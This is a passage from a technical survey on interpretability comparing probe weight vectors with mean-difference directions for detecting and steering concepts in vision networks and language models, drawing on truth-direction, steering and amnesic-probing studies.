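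With these values of a, b and the noise, pushing along the mean difference disturbs f less than pushing along the filter when f and t agree on fewer than about 69 percent of examples. Above that, pushing along the filter disturbs f less.

#### The other feature always agrees with the concept

If f always equals t, the mean difference points along a + b. Within each class only the noise varies, and it has the same variance in every direction, so the filter also points along a + b. This is aliasing, as in Jayabahu's ally trials, and no choice of estimator can resolve it.

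| Relation between f and t | Direction | As a reader: weight on f per unit of weight on t | As a push: change in f per unit of change in t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Mean difference | 0.60 | 0 |
| Independent | Filter | 0.05 | −0.56 |
| Agree on 95% of examples | Mean difference | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Agree on 95% of examples | Filter | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Always agree | Both | 1 | 1 |

Which method is better depends on how the other features relate to the label. If they are unrelated to it, the filter is better for detecting the concept and the mean difference is better for steering. This is one reason the most accurate truth probe need not be the best direction for steering a language model. If another feature correlates strongly with the label, the mean difference includes the full difference in that feature between the two classes, and the filter can be the cleaner direction for both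 detection and steering.

When two features always agree in the data, only different data can help separate their directions. In the training photographs Fel and colleagues used, the background always matched the type of bird. To find the background direction, they placed each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background and averaged the differences in activation. Each pair showed the same bird, so its type could not contribute to the result.

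### Recovering the pattern from a fitted probe

Haufe and colleagues tested their conversion on simulated recordings with a known pattern. Each of 100 datasets had 1,000 measurements from 64 channels. The recordings were 10 percent signal, 60 percent interference from another source, and 30 percent noise. They fitted logistic regression to the labels and compared its weights with the known pattern.

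The correlation was 0.44 for ordinary logistic regression. Penalising large weights raised it to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. After conversion, the correlations for all three methods were between 0.96 and 0.99. The unconverted filters consistently had large weights, across the datasets, on one corner of the simulated sensor grid that contained no signal.

Real recordings allow a different check, because the electric field of a small source in the brain has a predictable shape on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from the scalp recording of a resting person. The fields of single sources correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56.

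A simpler calculation can sometimes replace the conversion. For linear discriminant analysis, the conversion returns exactly the mean difference, which a researcher with labeled data could compute without a probe. In the simulation, the covariance of each channel with the label recovered the pattern as well as the converted classifiers did. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) confirms that the conversion completely removes the influence of suppressor variables for unregularised linear discriminant analysis.

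The result is no longer exact with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Haufe and colleagues show that under a very strong ridge penalty, which penalises the squared length of the weight vector, the filter becomes the mean difference. Multiplying by the covariance then moves it away from the pattern again. In the two-dimensional example with f independent of t, this multiplication would give (2.69, 1.92), about 36 degrees from a. Pushing along that direction would raise f by 1.92 per unit of t, which is far worse than pushing along the original filter.

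*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) objects that the converted pattern depends on a probe's weights only through the scores they produce. Two probes with very different weights have the same pattern if their scores on the data are identical. The pattern describes how the activations vary with the score, but it cannot explain how either probe combines the components.

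Errors in the score carry over into the pattern, so Haufe and colleagues recommend checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. They also acknowledge that neither filters nor patterns can separate processes that occur together. Two brain processes may be active together because of how the brain works or because the experimenter's stimuli happened to trigger both, and we can't tell which from the recordings alone.

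### Concept vectors in vision networks

Researchers who study image classifiers often call a concept's direction a concept activation vector, and usually take it from the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues compared these weights with pattern-based vectors in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022). For a yes-or-no concept, a pattern-based vector is the difference between the mean activations of examples with and without the concept.

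The experiments used networks trained on skin photographs, hand X-rays and synthetic birds, with images edited to add or remove one concept, such as a timestamp in the corner. The change in activation between the two versions of an image served as the true concept direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier, the pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction than the filters were, but the filters were better at separating images with and without the concept. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the reference is also a difference in activations.

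Filters also depend on the units of measurement. Pahde and colleagues proved that if one component of the activation becomes a thousand times larger, unregularised logistic regression makes its weight a thousand times smaller. The predicted probabilities stay the same, but the weight vector turns away from the component that now varies the most. The pattern's entry for that component grows a thousandfold, in proportion to the component itself.

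Testing the wrong direction can lead to a wrong conclusion about what a network uses. A common test moves the activation slightly along the concept vector and checks whether the network's output for a class goes up. Pahde and colleagues ran this test on a two-dimensional classifier they built so that its output did not depend on the concept. Moving along the pattern correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, but moving along the filter gave a positive or negative sensitivity, depending on the angle of an unrelated feature.

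They then penalized sensitivity along the concept vector while fine-tuning networks, to stop the networks from relying on artifacts such as the timestamp. Before this correction, an attribution method traced 62 percent of the evidence behind VGG-16's decisions to the timestamp region. Pattern-based vectors reduced this share to 26 percent, while the four types of filter reduced it only to between 54 and 60 percent.

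The mean difference was not always better. For ResNet-18 and hand X-rays with altered brightness, the best filter gave 74 percent accuracy on images with the artifact, compared with 67 percent for the mean difference. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may have correlated with the artifact's direction. That would fit the two-dimensional example, where correlation with another feature makes the mean difference worse. They still recommend filters for detecting whether a concept is present.

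Fel and colleagues place filters and mean differences on a single scale. They look for the direction that maximises

R² × V^γ

where R² measures how well the score along the direction predicts the concept, V is the variance of the activations along it, and γ sets how much the variance counts. At γ = 0 the result is the least-squares filter, and at γ = 1 it is the mean difference. For very large γ it approaches the direction of greatest variance, whether or not that has anything to do with the concept.

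They tested directions along this scale on the bird photographs by penalising a classifier for relying on the background direction, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Accuracy was about 61 to 63 percent at the filter end, rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell. Many directions, including the mean difference, therefore worked about equally well.

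Some methods use both directions. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn a pair for each concept from unlabeled images. They use the decoding direction to locate the concept in an image and the encoding direction to test how the network's prediction responds when the concept changes. They need both to estimate how much the concept in one part of an image contributed to a prediction.

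### Few examples and many dimensions

The calculations so far assume known averages and covariances. In practice researchers have to estimate them, and the covariance is difficult to estimate because an activation with 4,096 components has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than components, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so researchers cannot apply the filter formula without regularisation.

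Logistic regression has a related problem. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that with so few examples, the classes are almost always perfectly separable. The fitting penalty then has no minimum, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier makes its correct predictions more confident and lowers the penalty further, so the weights keep growing.

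In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when gradient descent trains logistic regression on separable data, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin direction. This is why Kumar and colleagues' result applies to logistic regression. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) describes the same limit for logistic regression with a ridge penalty that shrinks to zero. The maximum-margin direction depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

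Soudry and colleagues also show that the convergence is very slow, so a probe trained for an ordinary number of steps may stop well short of the limit. A strong ridge penalty keeps the direction close to the mean difference. In logistic regression, this happens because the loss falls fastest along the mean difference when the weights are near zero. Two researchers who both report a logistic-regression direction may therefore have quite different vectors if they used different penalties or training lengths. Pahde and colleagues found that filters fitted to few examples also varied with the random seed.

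The gap between the methods can also shrink in high dimensions. If the noise is spread evenly over far more dimensions than there are examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular and almost equally long. Every example then lies about equally close to the boundary, and the maximum-margin direction approaches the mean difference. Strong shared features, such as f in the two-dimensional example, keep the two directions different.

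Computing a mean difference requires no matrix inverse, but the estimate still has sampling error. Suppose a concept moves an activation with 4,096 components from −a to +a, where a has length one. No other feature is present, and the noise variance is 0.25 in each component. The true mean difference has length 2. With 50 examples per class, the random error in the estimate has a length of about 6.4, because small errors add up over thousands of components. The estimated direction is about 73 degrees from a and classifies about 72 percent of new examples correctly, compared with 98 percent for a itself.

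The angle falls to about 45 degrees with 500 examples per class and to about 18 degrees with 5,000. More examples do not reduce the tilt that a correlate causes, because the correlate shifts the true class averages as well as the estimated ones.

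## Truth directions from mean differences and from logistic regression

The choice between the two kinds of truth direction first arose in attempts to steer models. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make Meta's LLaMA models answer more truthfully without retraining them. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, to fit a linear probe to each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). The best probe classified 83.3 percent of held-out answers correctly. While the model wrote an answer, they shifted the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes along a truth direction. In Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

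Li et al. (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried steering a model along the probe's weights, the mean difference and a direction from Contrast-Consistent Search. Moving along the weights is the fastest way to raise the probe's own estimate that an answer is true, but the mean difference steered the model better. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, then compared the directions systematically.

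### Statements about cities and their negations

Marks and Tegmark used simple statements that a language model was very likely to classify correctly as true or false. Each of their main datasets follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". In some datasets they inserted "not" into the city or Spanish statements, and in others they joined two city statements with "and" or "or". For the false city statements, they picked wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so a probe could not do well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

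True statements are often more probable as text than false ones, so *The Geometry of Truth* includes a dataset of 10,000 text fragments that are unrelated to factual truth. LLaMA-13B wrote the fragments, and each ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe fitted to this dataset learns to separate likely from unlikely text.

To find the relevant activations, Marks and Tegmark used patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Their prompt listed statements marked TRUE or FALSE and ended with an unmarked one, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They copied activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. In LLaMA-2-13B, copying activations at three places moved the answer towards TRUE. Activations over the city's name probably identified the city, and activations at the end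 of the prompt encoded the answer. The third place was the end of the statement, including the full stop, in the early and middle layers. Marks and Tegmark took their truth directions from there because they hypothesised that the network represents the whole statement as true or false at that point.

In activations at the end of the statement, true and false statements about cities separate along a clear axis, and so do their negated versions. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the two axes are roughly perpendicular. They point in opposite directions in earlier layers and line up in later ones. True and false statements in the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets also separate in opposite directions in the 13B model, but along a common direction in the 70B model.

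The paper's first version offered three explanations for the perpendicular axes:

- The network has no truth feature, only features that correlate with truth in some datasets.
- The network represents the truth of different kinds of statement separately.
- The network represents truth alongside other features, and one of these agrees with truth in one dataset and disagrees with it in the other.

The final version, from 2024, develops the third idea with the example of close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so the association feature is high in true city statements but also in false negated ones. Suppose truth moves the activation along t and association moves it along r. The axis is then t + r for city statements and t − r for negated statements. If t and r are perpendicular and equally long, the two axes are also perpendicular. If r is much longer than t, the axes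 point in nearly opposite directions, and if t is much longer than r, they nearly coincide.

The change across layers fits this account if the network computes association first and truth later. But the same pattern would appear if t stood for another property that matches truth in both datasets. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "uncontroversial" or "widely believed" using the statements in their datasets.

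### The intervention and its results

To test whether the directions affect the network's judgement, Marks and Tegmark added them to the activations over the end of the last statement in the prompt, at several layers. They tested directions fitted to city statements on statements about Spanish words, so the directions had to work on a new subject. They measured PD, the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, and computed

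normalized indirect effect = (PD for false statements after the push − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

Suppose PD averages −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones. If adding the vector raises the average for false statements to 0.27, the effect is 0.77. The reverse test subtracts the vector from true statements and measures how far PD moves towards its average for false ones. An effect above 1 means PD moved past the other class's average.

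| Model | Direction fitted to city statements | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Mean difference | 0.58 | 0.89 |

In the 13B model, the mean-difference direction had roughly five to six times the effect of the logistic-regression direction, although the two methods classified statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the two directions were almost equally effective at making the model treat false statements as true, and logistic regression was better at making it treat true statements as false. The paper's general conclusion that mean differences are more causally involved in the output therefore depends heavily on the 13B model.

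Size may not be the reason for the change. The paper's first version compared LLaMA-2-13B with the original LLaMA-13B. When used to make the model treat false statements as true, the logistic direction had an effect of 0.21 in the newer model and 0.52 in the older one. The mean difference had effects of 0.77 and 0.72. The logistic direction's effect therefore differed between two models of the same size by a large part of the gap later found between 13B and 70B. The patching results also varied within the 70B model, which gathered information at the end of city statements but not at the end of Spanish ones.

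The fitting data also mattered. In the first version, adding negated city statements raised the logistic direction's effects in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.21 and 0.24 to 0.37 and 0.69, and the mean difference's effects from 0.77 and 0.81 to 0.85 and 0.95. The third explanation predicts this, because close association should largely cancel when the data contain both kinds of statement. A comparison on city statements alone may therefore exaggerate the weakness of logistic regression.

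### How the scaling shortens the logistic vector

The effect of the intervention also depends on how far each vector moves the activations. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements makes its probe give the same output as it does for the average activation for true statements. This rule makes the logistic vector shorter than the mean difference, though their paper does not derive this result.

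Let m be the mean difference, and let u be the logistic-regression direction scaled to length one. Adding su to an activation raises its score along u by s. The average true statement scores u · m higher than the average false one, so the rule requires

s = u · m = |m| cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two directions. For the mean difference, the same rule gives a vector of length |m|. At an angle of 60 degrees, the logistic vector is therefore half as long.

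If the rest of the network responded only to movement along m, the logistic vector would have cos² φ times the effect of the mean difference. One factor of cos φ comes from the shorter step and the other from the different direction. In the 13B model, the measured ratios are 0.13/0.77 = 0.17 and 0.19/0.90 = 0.21. Under this assumption, they correspond to angles of 66 and 63 degrees, and the logistic effects would have been about 0.32 and 0.41 if the vectors had been equally long. The shorter step would then explain part of the gap, but the mean difference would still be more than twice as effective at equal length.

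This calculation is only a rough guide. It can't produce a ratio above 1, but the 70B model showed one for turning true statements into false ones. The network's answer probabilities are also not linear in the activations, and Marks and Tegmark added the vector at several layers, so the additions accumulate in the residual stream.

Both vectors are scaled to raise the logistic probe's score along u by the same amount, u · m. If the 13B model's answers depended only on that score, the two vectors would have had the same effect. Their effects were very different, so the model must respond to something in the mean difference that the probe does not measure. That could be part of the model's truth representation or a different feature that also influences the answer.

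The same difference in length affects a later result that appears to confirm the finding. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probe directions by reflecting each activation across the plane that is perpendicular to the direction and passes through the average activation. Again, the mean difference affected the output most. But with equal numbers of true and false examples, the reflection moves the average false statement by exactly (u · m)u, which is the scaled logistic vector in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, so the two results share the same ambiguity.

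Li and colleagues instead set the step to a multiple of the standard deviation of the activations along the direction. Activations usually vary less along a filter, so this rule also tends to shorten its step. In the two-dimensional example with an independent interfering feature, the standard deviation is 0.97 along the filter and 1.64 along the mean difference, so the filter's step would be 59 percent as long as the mean difference's, compared with 83 percent under Marks and Tegmark's rule.

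### A direction for likely text that changes truth judgements

The mean difference between likely and unlikely text classified true and false statements poorly. Yet steering LLaMA-2-13B with it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. It was more than five times as effective at making the model treat false statements as true as the direction found by logistic regression on true and false city statements.

This result remains unexplained. Perhaps the network uses a statement's probability as evidence of its truth. On the Spanish statements in the test, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. Pushing the network towards "likely" could therefore produce the same answers as pushing it towards "true".

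The likely-text direction might also contain a truth component. Likely continuations make sense more often than unlikely ones, so the average difference between them could include some of the features that distinguish true statements from false ones. As in the earlier two-dimensional examples, other features could dominate the direction's scores and make it a poor classifier, while the truth component still changes the network's answer when the whole vector is added.

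Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a reason to expect truth and text prediction to be closely connected. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the text that followed. This explains how a truth direction could emerge from learning to predict text, but not why a direction for likely text should change truth judgements.

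Negated statements can test the first possibility. For negated Spanish statements, the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89, because the most likely continuation of "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean" is the correct translation, which makes the statement false. If the network learns from the examples in the prompt that likely statements are the true ones, the effect of the likely-text direction should weaken or reverse when all the statements contain "not", while a direction that carries truth should keep its effect.

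Marks and Tegmark's evidence that the network represents more than probability comes mainly from classification. Probes for likely text fail to classify statements as true or false, and truth probes work on datasets where probability and truth disagree. The interventions provide weaker evidence because the test statements hardly separate truth from probability. The mean difference fitted to city statements had effects of 0.77 and 0.90, larger than those of the mean difference for likely text, but truth and probability also have a correlation of 0.85 in those city statements.

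### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dealt with the step-length problem by adjusting each push until it had the same side effect. They also compared more than two directions, using the continuous family

w = (C + λI)⁻¹m

Here C is the within-class covariance, m is the mean difference and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is very large, the covariance has almost no influence and w points along the mean difference. Smaller values make w a more accurate classifier, up to a point. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per component of the activation. With fewer examples than components, the family of directions produced by varying λ did not reach the exact filter, so they limit their claims to this family and exclude trained logistic probes.

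They measured the side effect as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They then compared how strongly each direction steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B when this change was held at a fixed, small value. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA and measured how much steering widened the gap in log-probability between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured the odds of positive words over negative ones.

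Directions with λ near τ were the best probes, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. The best directions for steering were much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness. For the same side effect, steps along directions at the probe end could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as steps along the mean difference, so step length does not explain why those directions had less effect.

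Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for both concepts. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing were, although the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness at the earliest layer tested in Llama, where pushing along the mean difference slightly reduced the preference for true answers.

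An intermediate direction often steered better than the mean difference, so the count of 59 is not the number of times the mean difference was the best direction. In the main experiment, the texts used to compute the directions differed from the steering prompts, so Sadeghi and Becker ran a second comparison with the same format for both. The table gives each effect relative to that of the mean difference, which is set to 1. Sadeghi and Becker selected the intermediate direction on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

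| Concept and model | λ = τ, different texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Selected direction, different texts | Selected direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
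| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

When the directions were computed on full reviews but used to steer on short excerpts, an intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference for sentiment in all three models. With matched texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, so it came largely from the mismatch between texts.

Gemma's truthfulness results changed the other way. With matched texts, even the direction at λ = τ steered better than the mean difference. Most of the change came from a drop in the mean difference's effect, from 0.56 to 0.19, when Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the steering prompt. They also found that Gemma's mean difference has a large component that helps with neither probing nor steering, so reducing that component could improve the direction.

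The best direction also depended on the layer. For truthfulness in Qwen at layer 20, an intermediate direction was 2.4 times as effective as the mean difference, which was only a fifth as effective there as at layer 14. Steering with a third concept, whether the model lacked a correct answer, made the models say "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied, the probe direction raised the rate of "I don't know" answers in Llama by 32 percentage points, compared with 44 for the mean difference. The two directions were about equally effective in Qwen and Gemma.

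Sadeghi and Becker predicted much of the pattern by multiplying the cosine between each direction and the mean difference by the relative length of the push that the side-effect limit allowed. The predicted curve correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in all six combinations of model and concept. But it underestimated the effects of some intermediate directions, so movement perpendicular to the mean difference also contributed to steering. Partial correlation with another feature could explain this, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

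### When the mean difference had the weakest effect

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ranked the mean difference last among four directions. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The researchers labelled these "neither" because a model could not have learned whether they were true.

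They compared the mean difference with three other methods:

- TTPD, from *Truth Is Universal*, fits a direction for truth together with a direction for whether a statement is negated.
- A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the largest margin between classes.
- sAwMIL, their own method, trains SVMs on all the tokens of a sentence and works out which tokens indicate whether it is true.

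For the causal test, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut each statement off before its final part, as in "The city of Riga is located in". They pushed the activation at the last remaining token along the direction, and then in the opposite direction. Each time, they recorded how the log-probability of the correct continuation, "Latvia", and of a random continuation of the same length changed. The effect specific to truth is

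β = (change for correct − change for random, pushing forwards) − (change for correct − change for random, pushing backwards)

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided the absolute value of β by the standard deviation of the variation their statistical model left unexplained. They call this score the normalized interaction effect (NIE). At the strongest push, pooled over all models and datasets, the mean difference scored 0.155, TTPD 0.411 and sAwMIL 0.439, with the SVM between the mean difference and TTPD. Marks and Tegmark also use the abbreviation NIE, for the normalized indirect effect, but the two measures have different scales, so 0.155 is not comparable with 0.77.

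### What could explain the conflict

| Study | Compared with the mean difference | Where the push acts | Measured outcome | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Logistic regression | At the end of a complete statement | Answer TRUE or FALSE | Set by each probe's own score |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Covariance-adjusted directions | From just before the answer onwards | Log-probability of true and false answers | Same side effect on neutral text |
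| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | SVM, TTPD and sAwMIL | Just before the answer | Log-probability of correct and random continuations | Strongest push tested |

None of the four directions in the *Trilemma* test comes from logistic regression, so the result does not directly reverse Marks and Tegmark's ranking. The SVM is the closest substitute, because logistic regression tends towards the maximum-margin direction when the classes are separable. But the SVM learned to separate true statements from both false statements and statements about invented things, while the mean difference used only true and false statements. The SVM's direction may therefore partly reflect whether the network recognises the names in a statement.

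The tests also push activations at different positions. Marks and Tegmark pushed them at the end of a statement and had the model judge whether it was true. In the *Trilemma* test, the push comes while the statement is still incomplete and has no truth value, although the mean difference is computed from the last tokens of complete statements. sAwMIL learns from tokens throughout the sentence, including those before the answer, so its direction may be better suited to that position.

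This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because Sadeghi and Becker's experiment had a similar mismatch. They computed truth directions at the end of complete answers, started pushing before the answer, and measured the log-probability of true answers. Directions near the mean difference still generally steered best. However, they kept pushing through the answer's tokens, so the push also acted closer to the position where they had computed the directions.

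The way Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad standardised their effects may also have lowered the mean difference's score. They subtracted the change for random continuations, which removes a shift that affects all continuations equally. But a direction whose effect varies greatly between statements leaves more unexplained variation, which lowers its score even if its average effect is large. A mean difference that includes several other features could have such uneven effects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also took the absolute value, so a direction scores equally well whether it makes correct continuations more or less likely.

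Regularisation could explain some conflicts between other studies of probe directions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested it on linear regression, which predicts a number from the activations, with a ridge penalty. If the columns of the activation data are rotated so that they vary independently, the weight on each resulting direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

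where λ is the penalty strength and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction with very little variance can receive a large weight because of a tiny accidental covariance with the target. A penalty limits this weight. For a yes-or-no label, a very strong one again gives the mean difference.

Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people, then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's. They measured the squared error between the decade the model then predicted and the second person's birth decade. The unpenalised probe predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but intervening along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained to produce the right change in output reduced it to 6.4.

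This test also mixes the effect of direction with that of step length, because the size of the replacement depended on how much the activations varied along each direction. The activations varied very little along the unpenalised direction, so replacing one person's value with another's changed them very little.

Steering improved as the penalty increased to an intermediate value, then worsened with stronger penalties. Similarly, intermediate directions sometimes performed best in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. Two studies that report steering with "the probe direction" could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they chose different penalties.

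## Decodable, used and steerable as three separate properties

A direction is steerable if adding it to the activations changes the output in the intended way. Studies of truth directions differ on which direction steers best, and steering results alone cannot show whether the network uses that direction without intervention. Experiments on other concepts distinguish the three properties more clearly, partly because some used networks whose tasks did not require the concept.

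### Information a network carries but does not need

Early critics of probing worried that an accurate probe might have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. Their control task gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "run" might always count as an adverb. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

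A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags.

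Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe's own capacity. Its prompt-based probe reached 74 percent accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the other tests suggested the opposite. Activations encode which word they came from, and the random tag depends only on the word, so part of the accuracy on random tags reflects information in the activations.

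A control task built around a specific correlate can test whether a probe relies on it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform the control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they read something besides position.

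A selective probe can still detect information that the network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. They then probed the networks for tense on new sentences and compared them with networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

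For one of the four architectures, the probe identified tense with 82.8 percent accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9 percent after ordinary training, where chance is 50 percent. The target verbs in the probe's test data did not appear in its training data, so memorising verbs cannot explain the result. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained starting word vectors. With random starting vectors, accuracy for the same architecture fell to about 61 percent.

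The design removes any reason for the network to learn to use tense, but Ravichander and colleagues did not test whether changing the encoded tense affected the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) added this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, using the repeated fit-and-remove procedure that Kumar and colleagues later criticised. They stopped when a new linear probe could do no better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random directions.

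| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

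A probe could identify phrase starts with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information lowered it by 32 points. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removal hurt performance.

The grammatical relation row is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves very little, so the random baseline collapsed too. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This fully restored word prediction for part of speech but brought it only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

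Kumar and colleagues found a flaw in the removal procedure. It makes a property look more used than it is, so it does not weaken the result for phrase starts. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats amnesic probing with methods meant to remove the target property more precisely.

Two features of the experiment limit what "unused" means here. Elazar and colleagues intervened just before the final prediction, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have processed the phrase boundaries. The figures in the table also come from a test in which BERT could see the words it was predicting. When it had to predict hidden words, as it was trained to do, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent. Information that is irrelevant to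 one output can therefore still be slightly useful for another.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs that never showed a certain microscope artifact, then examined it with images in which they had inserted one. The early layers encoded the artifact, and the later ones filtered most of it out. But as they made the artifact coincide more often with melanoma in the test images, a linear probe assigned it growing importance in the last two layers, up to 12 percent of the total. Their own method, which divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts and the outcome together, assigned it less than 1 percent.

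### Accurate detection with weak control

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked whether a direction that predicts a behavior can also be used to change it. They took a correct chain of reasoning that Gemma-2-9B-IT had written, corrupted one step, and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or carry it through to a wrong answer. Linear probes predicted, with an AUROC of up to 0.78, whether it would carry the error through.

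Jia and Mu then added a layer-21 logistic-regression direction for this outcome at strengths from −10 to 10. Across 11,556 generations, including controls, it did no better than random directions. None of the 726 continuations that had ignored the error changed type, and nearly all of those that had carried the error through still did. There were too few examples of open correction to draw conclusions about them.

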